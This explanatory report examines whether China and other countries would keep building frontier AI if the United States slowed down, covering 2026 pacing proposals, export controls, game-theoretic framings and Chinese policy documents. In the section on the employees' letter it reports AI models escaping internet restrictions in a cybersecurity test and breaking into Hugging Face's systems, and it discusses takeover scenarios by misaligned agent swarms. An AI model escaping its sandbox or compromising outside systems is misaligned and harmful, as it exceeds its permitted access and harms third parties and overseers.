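# Would China and other countries keep developing AI if the United States slowed down?

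## The question and the proposals that raised it

American companies build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models. During 2026 the heads of several of those companies said the work should slow down, and more than a thousand employees asked for a way to slow it. The most common objection is that China and other countries would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress. Five days later, in an interview covered in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China."

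Bessent claimed that China would continue developing AI, while Johnson claimed that China would win. Neither mentioned how fast Chinese development would go. The objection therefore raises three questions: whether programmes outside the United States would continue, how fast they would go, and whether any would overtake the American one.

A "yes" to the first question does not settle the third. Suppose country A is nine months ahead of country B, and each makes one month of progress per calendar month. If A drops to half speed for a year while B continues at full speed, A makes six months of progress and B makes twelve, so A is still ahead, but by three months instead of nine. If A stayed at half speed, B would catch up eighteen months after the slowdown began. If A stopped completely, B would catch up in nine.

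More generally, if A leads by L months, and A and B make a and b months of progress per month, B catches up after L / (b − a) months. If a is at least as large as b, B never catches up. B's speed may also depend on A's, because B can learn from what A builds. If B fell to 0.7 when A fell to 0.5, B would take forty-five months to catch up instead of eighteen. The formula's weak point is that it assumes steady speeds. If AI systems began to do much of the research themselves, whoever had the better systems would also move faster, and a small lead could grow into a large one.

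### Models, chips and copying

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust during training until the model predicts and acts well. The chips, data centres and electricity used for this are called compute. Compute matters because models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more of it for training. Developers also need it to try out new ideas and to run finished models for customers, which is called inference. A company must divide its chips among these jobs, so a government could slow research by regulating how they are divided, without closing any data centres.

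Most leading American developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models. Chinese companies favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which nobody can recall once they are released. The Center for American Progress describes openness as a centrepiece of China's global AI strategy, and cites the Kimi K3 model that China's Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

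Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, but a company that relies on it needs a stronger model to copy. After the release of Kimi K3, White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission.

Export controls are the main American instrument for holding China back. They limit the sale of advanced chips and of the machines that make them, and Washington has both tightened and loosened them:

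- **October 2022:** the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.
- **October 2023:** the department lowered its thresholds to catch chips that Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, had designed to fall just below the first limits.
- **December 2024:** it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools.
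- **April to August 2025:** the Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, then let sales resume in return for a share of the revenue.
- **December 2025 and January 2026:** President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, and the department moved to reviewing such exports case by case.
- **June 2026:** the department turned from chips to models. It ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. According to the Center for American Progress, the models were off the market for weeks.

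### Four kinds of slowdown

How much opportunity a US slowdown gives rivals depends a good deal on the kind of slowdown Washington chooses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked through several designs in the summer of 2026, and its *How to pace the US frontier* is the most concrete treatment of the domestic options.

A **full halt** forbids companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Even this would not stop all progress, because staff could still stockpile training data for use after the halt and find cheaper ways to run existing models. The group regards a halt as a stopgap until regulators have something better.

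A **cap on research** lets development continue with fewer resources. In one version, companies must devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement discourages companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because they would have to share the results with competitors. Another version would bar companies from using a model in AI research until nine months after it finished training. That rule would slow research only a little if AI contributes little to it, and a great deal if AI does most of it. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development therefore has less reason to oppose the rule.

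A **release delay** keeps a finished model from the public for longer while work continues inside the company. It costs revenue but need not shrink the lead in the laboratory, and it makes foreign companies wait longer for outputs to distil. The United States has already tried a mild form of this. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of its GPT-5.6 model.

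Finally, there are **safety rules that add work**, such as audits, tests and risk reports. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Rules like this take staff time and cause some delay but don't limit capability. They can become stricter, though. In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on risk, with independent assessors estimating the danger at each company. Its illustrative ceiling is about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and a company that could not get below it would have to stop whatever was causing the risk.

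Any of the four becomes a unilateral slowdown if it binds only American developers. The objection is aimed at that case, but few of the 2026 proposals fit it neatly.

### From the employees' letter to the September essay

In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic favoured a pause only if well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions." The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models got past internet restrictions during a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two companies paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training.

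On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It starts from the premise that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." More than 1,000 people signed within about a week, and the total eventually passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. It does not specify how development should be paced or how fast it should go. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reads it as a call to build a capacity for pacing through international coordination. On that reading, the signatories were not asking the United States to slow down first, so the objection that China will not stop is about whether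 the international effort can succeed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents (one equally ready to pursue aims its developers never intended) might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

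Pacing, as Amodei defined it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. It means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, including a waiver from antitrust law, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out.
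3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes a third step that begins with two smaller measures: a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A more ambitious measure follows, an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought a full global pause was unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

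In the essay, Amodei argued that American companies may slow down, but that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" they hold over China, a phrase quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If they slowed further, he argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps gain military dominance. The Indian Express paraphrased this as opposition to any unilateral slowdown while Chinese laboratories remain free to advance, but the quoted rule allows a slowdown that uses up part of the lead.

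A larger lead therefore gives more time, and Amodei wanted democracies to keep theirs "as large as possible", a phrase quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He proposed tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad, better protection from theft, and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. The New Indian Express complained that he was asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible only if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States. Amodei also hoped that pacing would give safety work "an extra year or two", yet by his own later estimate American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Under the rule about the lead, the full benefit would require China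 to slow down as well, either by agreement or because of the controls.

### Backing, refusal and the November essay

Other laboratory heads agreed quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit independent evaluators. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the risks as overblown. Altman's promise on evaluators was specific, but The New Indian Express observed that none of the endorsements named a rate of development, so they did not commit the companies to any particular pace.

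President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, telling reporters in Ireland that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins." The next day he called the warnings a hoax. He left room for some guardrails but didn't say which, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them and to stop pretending that they needed permission. In Congress, Representative Ro Khanna of California went further than Amodei and wanted a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb the country's development, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry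 Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The White House then got the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to sign a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. These safety rules add cost, but none of them limits how fast the companies develop AI.

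Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned from the three steps to legislation. The essay names five principles for a federal law:

1. risk assessment requirements;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing the frontier of AI.

The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. Congress would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new model could help build its successors. Of the four types of slowdown, this is a cap on using AI for AI research, and it is much shorter than the AI Futures Project's nine months. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he backed three bills on chip exports and chip security.

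Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was not possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the first reason as an objection to a pause that China does not join, and asked Amodei to say plainly whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. The request is fair, because only the first reason depends on what China does, and someone who held the other two might oppose a pause even if China joined.

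Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that the company wanted the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also adopted its own short waiting period. For the first 14 days after training, a model that advances the frontier may do safety work but may not help develop later models. Freedom Bunker adds that general releases of new frontier models are on hold until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

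Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". They are roughly a ninth to a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months, but the actual loss is probably smaller because other research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. In any case, the nearest competitors are American. Google, whose AI chief had backed the September call, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

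## Three answers and who gives them

A slowdown that bound every American developer would leave China as the main competitor. People give three answers about what China would do then. Some expect it to continue at full speed and take the lead. Others expect it to continue more slowly, because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. Still others doubt that China is racing at all and think it might slow down too.

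In the example of countries A and B, these people disagree about what determines B's speed. Those who expect China to take the lead assume B makes one month of progress per month whatever A does. Those who expect China to lag think B slows down when A does. Those who doubt that there is a race think B's speed depends on B's own goals, which may differ from A's.

### China would continue at full speed and take the lead

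Bessent, Johnson and Trump each gave part of this answer in September. Bessent's part was that the Chinese won't pause, Johnson's that regulation would lose the race, and Trump's that whoever wins AI wins. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. China will not slow down because the United States does.
2. Chinese developers can keep up their speed even if American companies give them less to learn from.
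3. A long enough American slowdown would therefore put China ahead.
4. The country that is ahead when AI becomes powerful enough will be able to dominate the others.
5. Chinese dominance would be worse than the dangers of developing AI quickly.

The conclusion that the United States should not slow down depends on Chinese developers keeping up their speed, which none of the three politicians addressed.

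Amodei gave the best argument that China would keep developing AI, in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He argued that if the two countries are about even, each has every reason to continue because the technology has so much economic and military value. American companies also compete with one another, but a single law can bind them all. No authority can bind both the United States and China, so neither can count on the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that both stop. Amodei expected the two governments to race by default.

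Opponents of American AI bills had already been using the argument for a year or more by then, according to Amodei. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). AGI means a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which performed as well as recent American models such as OpenAI's o1. A commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank, describes the alarm that followed. Until then the United States had seemed comfortably ahead, because at least four American companies were at the frontier and no Chinese ones were. Trump called r1 a wake-up call, and many people urged the government to make sure that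 America won.

The claim that the leader will dominate rests on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. The paper documents this doctrine using the writings of executives, forecasters and strategists. On this view, once recursive self-improvement takes hold, the country with the better AI systems pulls further ahead each month. It also uses those systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough to cancel out nuclear deterrence. Eventually it gains what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can force every other country to stop, with little loss to itself.

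If the doctrine is right, a small lead at the critical moment is enough, and a badly timed slowdown could lose that lead for good. This is the most serious reason to refuse even a brief slowdown. Anthropic made a similar prediction about companies in a pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues cite. It said the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Google and OpenAI are still close competitors at the end of 2026, so no single company has pulled away yet.

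The doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with two other views. The first is that humanity would lose control of such systems, so it would matter much less which country had built them. The second is that AI will take over much human work but will not give any country the means to defeat the rest, so a country that fell behind would lose business but might recover it later. People who hold either view have less reason to fear a Chinese lead, even if they expect one.

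In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) also questions the step from leading to dominating. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead would be in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as software. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it creates a specific gap that one side can exploit, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other can neither detect nor recover from. A higher place on a leaderboard does not show that such a gap exists. The criticism applies to Amodei as much as to Bessent, because in a September essay Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger.

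The Trump administration's conduct is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the doctrine. It allowed sales of the H200, and by mid-September it had declined to sanction Chinese companies that systematically distilled American models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. One reason for the restraint is that Beijing can cut off the rare earths American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. A government that expected the leader in AI to dominate the world within a few years would probably risk a quarrel over minerals, but the administration seems to treat AI as one important interest among several.

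Politicians who oppose regulation for other reasons can also use the China argument without losing anything, and so can companies that would have to obey the rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow down geopolitical rivals. Because of these interests, hearing the prediction about China from many officials and executives adds little to the evidence for it, though it may still be true.

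### China would continue, but more slowly

A December 2026 ChinaTalk article argues that if the United States slowed down, China would probably slow down too, contrary to the common intuition that it would keep roughly its present speed and eventually take the lead. The article compares Chinese laboratories to a racing cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. It says they distil American models, and can also wait to see which techniques work, buy training data for much less than the first customers paid, and benefit from whatever spies steal. They would have less to draw on if American laboratories slowed down.

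ChinaTalk adds a reason why American companies would slow down less than people expect. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the step before, so a company that loses a share of its compute loses a smaller share of its progress. If each step takes ten times as much compute as the last, a company that had to give up half its compute would fall back by only about three tenths of a step. ChinaTalk judges that a limit on research compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that release delays would probably preserve the lead and might even widen it. If that is right, the United States could regulate without first getting an agreement with China.

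Stopping Chinese companies from copying would weaken this argument. If American companies blocked all distillation and theft, Chinese development would already be slower, and an American slowdown would do little to slow it further. The United States would have a larger lead but would lose it faster during a slowdown. Someone who favours both policies, as Amodei does, therefore can't expect the full benefit of both.

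The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion in the summer. In its plan for domestic pacing, the AI Futures Project gave these reasons for slowing down without waiting for Beijing:

- China might follow, because it also wants AI development to go safely.
- If China did not follow, Americans would still gain experience of running such rules, which would help if an international agreement became possible later.
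- The lead gives the United States some time to spend. If Chinese dominance came to look imminent, American companies could speed up again.
- American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. If they race to superhuman AI with their present security, China may have it soon after they do.

The last of these reverses the usual objection, because a country that slowed down while it improved its security could have a larger lead when AI reached superhuman level than one that raced ahead and had its models stolen. But slowing down would improve security only if companies used the time for it. A law that slowed research without requiring better protection would give up the lead without improving security.

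Speeding up again depends on knowing how close China is. Open-weight releases have made that fairly easy, since anyone can test the models. Anthropic has reported that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, which would make China's progress harder to judge. Under the dominance doctrine, a warning that arrives a few months late could be useless if AI is already doing most of the research. The AI Futures Project proposes letting regulators relax the limit on risk if China accelerated and tighten it if China adopted similar rules.

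The group does not expect domestic pacing to make AI safe. Its worked example assumes a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over if development goes at full speed, falling to about 40% with regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative, but the remaining risk is why members of the group want more than Amodei does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. American companies should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and they should then use up their lead by going as slowly as they could without losing.

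Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues more modestly that safety bills could be harmless in the race even if a real slowdown would not be. It concerns the bills that American legislators have discussed most, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Among other things, these require the largest companies to disclose the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. They add work but hardly slow development. The blog recommends that the United States stay ahead by protecting its advantage in compute, guarding its technical secrets and competing hard in applications.

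### How Amodei came to favour a limited slowdown

Amodei now thinks the United States can slow down within limits, but in 2025 he endorsed the argument against slowing down at all. He summed it up to ChinaTalk as "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead and beat us", and called it "absolutely correct." He also worried about the systems American companies were building, and he hoped export controls would let him act on both concerns. He suggested that if controls put the United States two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on making its own AI safe and still be in front, which it couldn't do in a close race.

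He thought an agreement was worth trying for, but he had little hope of one. He understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest when Americans approached them about safety. He told people who wanted a pause that their most important task was to produce compelling evidence of danger. The arguments available in 2025 worried him, but he thought they were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers stop.

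Over the following year Anthropic focused on widening the lead. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were in China or other restricted regions. That December its representative Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

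Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, set out two scenarios. In one, the US government tightens chip controls and curbs distillation, and democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. The company thought a lead of 12 to 24 months might be achievable. In the other, the US government leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese laboratories catch up or pull ahead. Anthropic wanted the larger lead partly for safety. It argued that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thought talks with China would go best from a position of strength. It called for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, but not for slower development in the United States.

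By September 2026 Amodei saw a use for a pause. In his first pacing essay, he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive people or act on their own in any serious way, so studying them revealed little about the dangers of stronger ones. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The Hugging Face incident had also provided some of the evidence of danger that he had asked others for in 2025.

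His view of the time gained by slowing down had changed far more than his view of China. The day after the essay appeared, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was that China and other adversaries might choose not to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. In 2025 he had imagined using a quarter of a two-year lead to slow down, and by 2026 he was prepared to use up to all of a lead he put at a year or less.

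Using up the whole lead would leave the two countries level, which Anthropic warned in May would discourage safety work. Amodei's rule therefore sets an outer limit on a slowdown. A government that followed the rule and also accepted the May paper would have to keep its slowdown well short of that limit, and Amodei has given no figure for how far.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in much of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. It was also telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Anthropic has since listed its shares, which were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Investors evidently did not expect the proposed waiting period to harm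 the company much.

Anthropic's commercial interest is most relevant to chip controls and curbs on distillation, which would hold back its Chinese competitors whether or not AI is dangerous. It explains less about the company's decisions to delay its own next model and turn away Chinese-owned customers, both of which put it at some commercial disadvantage.

### China is not racing, and might slow down too

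The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* rejects an assumption shared by both views described so far, that China wants to reach the same goal as the leading American companies. The essay argues that American technologists and policymakers have described an escalating race to AGI since the release of ChatGPT, and that this description is powerful but misleading. It says China's AI strategy prioritizes long-term development goals, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence.

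Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on the risks of AI, goes further. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He and three co-authors have also written about technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues compare the situation to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They add that some of the people who promote the race believe in it, while others may be inflating the danger deliberately.

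Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, combine this scepticism with an argument about what the United States should do:

1. China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence. It has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and its leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to get there first.
2. China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was doing so.
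3. A race would be dangerous for both countries, whoever won.
4. Both therefore have a vital interest in avoiding one.

They conclude that the United States should improve AI safety both on its own and with China, and should avoid provoking a race. Their account of the two countries' interests is close to what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, and races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side continues even if it is sure the other will stop. If the United States and China are in an assurance game, American restraint that China can observe might itself change what China does.

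The paper's title refers to three dangers of a race. At most one country can win, and it need not be the United States. A race could also lead to war, because each government would be unsure of the balance of power and afraid that it was about to shift. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could. A larger and more threatening American lead would strengthen that temptation, which counts against Amodei's wish for a lead "as large as possible."

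The third danger is that people lose control of AI altogether. A race leaves developers less time to make AI systems safe and gives an advantage to those who skip that work. People who want to stay ahead of China no matter what compare a safe American victory with a dangerous Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues reply that a hurried American victory might not be safe, and that people in both countries would suffer if American developers lost control.

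They also doubt that the United States would use its lead well. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Amodei said something similar in 2025. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires a government that cares about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home. Amodei and the AI Futures Project can answer that they are asking for laws requiring companies to use the time for safety, though it is uncertain whether Congress would pass them.

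Even if sceptics of the race are right about China's aims, China might not slow down. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals still benefits from better models, and its companies could overtake slower American ones while pursuing other goals. Beijing's aims could make an American slowdown safer only if they also slowed China's frontier development, for instance by sending compute and engineers elsewhere.

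The government's aims also don't determine what companies do. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established technology companies trying to build superintelligence, and cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that when many developers judge the danger differently, the least cautious one may determine the outcome. They mention a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes probably had no chance of reaching the frontier, but a few companies with enough compute could matter a great deal, even if their government was in no hurry.

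Public statements are also limited evidence of intentions, because a government racing in secret would have reason to say the same things. Beijing benefits if Americans see it as a reasonable partner whom Washington is trying to shut out. The state-backed Global Times took that line in September when it called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times. In the same editorial, the newspaper warned that excluding China from global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI. The editorial alone can't show whether that was a sincere concern or a useful argument against export controls.

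China's aims could also change. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might eventually become capable enough to let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely. If Chinese leaders came to think this was near, they would have a strong reason to race, whatever their current plans. The claim that China is not racing is therefore more reliable as a description of the present than as a forecast of what Beijing would do during an American slowdown a year or two from now.

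### Where the answers part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk of losing control of AI people should accept in order to avoid Chinese dominance. Much of the rest turns on questions of fact:

1. What are China's government and companies trying to build? The claim that China is not racing depends on the answer.
2. How large is China's effort, and how close has it come to the American frontier? A small lead leaves little room for any slowdown.
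3. How much does Chinese progress depend on American progress? If it depends heavily, China would slow down when the United States did, even against its will.
4. How much of the American lead would each kind of slowdown use up?
5. Would France and the rest of Europe carry on, and could they reach the frontier? All three answers are about China and leave this open.
6. Would Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states carry on, and with whose chips and models?
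7. When one country held back a dangerous or valuable technology in the past, what did its rivals do?
8. Would Beijing answer American restraint with restraint of its own, either unprompted or under an agreement that both sides could check?

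## What China's government and companies are trying to build

Sceptics of the race rely heavily on the Chinese government's published aims. Three documents matter most: a national AI plan from 2017, the "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, released in March 2026. Their numerical targets concern the size of the industry and how widely people use AI. Chinese leaders also want world-leading technology by 2030, but the targets include no date for AGI.

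### The published targets

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by the State Council, China's central government, set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The government wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, but acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Eight years later, the State Council (2025) issued the AI Plus opinions, instructing ministries and provinces to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The main targets are for the uptake of smart devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user).

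A five-year plan is the Chinese state's broadest statement of priorities, covering subjects from grain stores to space probes. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, lists 20 headline indicators. None is specific to AI, though two come close.

| Target year | Document | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2017 plan | AI "in step with globally advanced levels"; core industry above 150 billion yuan, related industries above 1 trillion |
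| 2025 | 2017 plan | "major breakthroughs in basic theories for AI"; "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level"; core industry above 400 billion yuan, related industries above 5 trillion |
| 2027 | AI Plus | "broad and deep integration of AI with six key fields"; penetration of new smart devices and agents "will exceed 70%" |
| 2030 | 2017 plan | "world-leading levels" in theories, technologies and applications; China "the world's primary AI innovation center"; core industry above 1 trillion yuan, related industries above 10 trillion |
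| 2030 | AI Plus | adoption of new smart devices and agents "will exceed 90%"; the intelligent economy "a major growth pole" |
| 2030 | Five-year plan | core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP, up from 10.5% in 2024; research spending growing by more than 7% a year |
| 2035 | AI Plus | China "fully entered the new intelligent economy and smart society development stage" |

The smart devices the State Council had in mind include cars, phones, computers, robots, household appliances and wearables. China could put AI in 90% of them with models well behind the frontier. Later instructions also promote adoption. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which CSET translated, sets a goal of selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises for other manufacturers to learn from.

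China's goals for 2030, set in 2017, include becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation, which would require catching up with the United States. That goal is nearly a decade old and predates today's chatbots, but it gives Beijing a public reason to care about China's rank in AI as well as its use of the technology.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

The five-year plan mentions general AI in only one sentence, in its chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. There, planners encourage work on several technologies, including agents and robots, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI." Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. An online commentary, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that the mention is less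 than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the planners may not grasp what AGI would mean.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, had already argued that the goal was much older and more important than this. Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, follows it through a series of official texts:

- The 2017 plan's research agenda includes "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory."
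- In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that scientists should venture into the uncharted zones of AI.
- In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI," and Anhui and Shanghai later had programmes of their own.
- In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.
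- In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan general-purpose and industry-specific models together.

Johnson concludes that breakthroughs at the frontier and the use of AI across the economy are the two inseparable parts of Beijing's strategy. Wide use brings in money and political support, and breakthroughs give the state control over the technology.

The opposite reading comes from Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, who told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI." On this account they want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories and government services. Chan describes three areas in which China is competing:

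- **Efficiency.** Chinese laboratories try to get more from each chip. One method is to activate only part of a model for each word it processes, and another is to store its parameters as less precise numbers.
- **Adoption.** Companies release open-weight models so that developers around the world will build on them, and then sell services around those models.
- **Physical integration.** China puts AI into cars, drones, phones and robots, where it can use its manufacturing base. The robot maker Unitree alone built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

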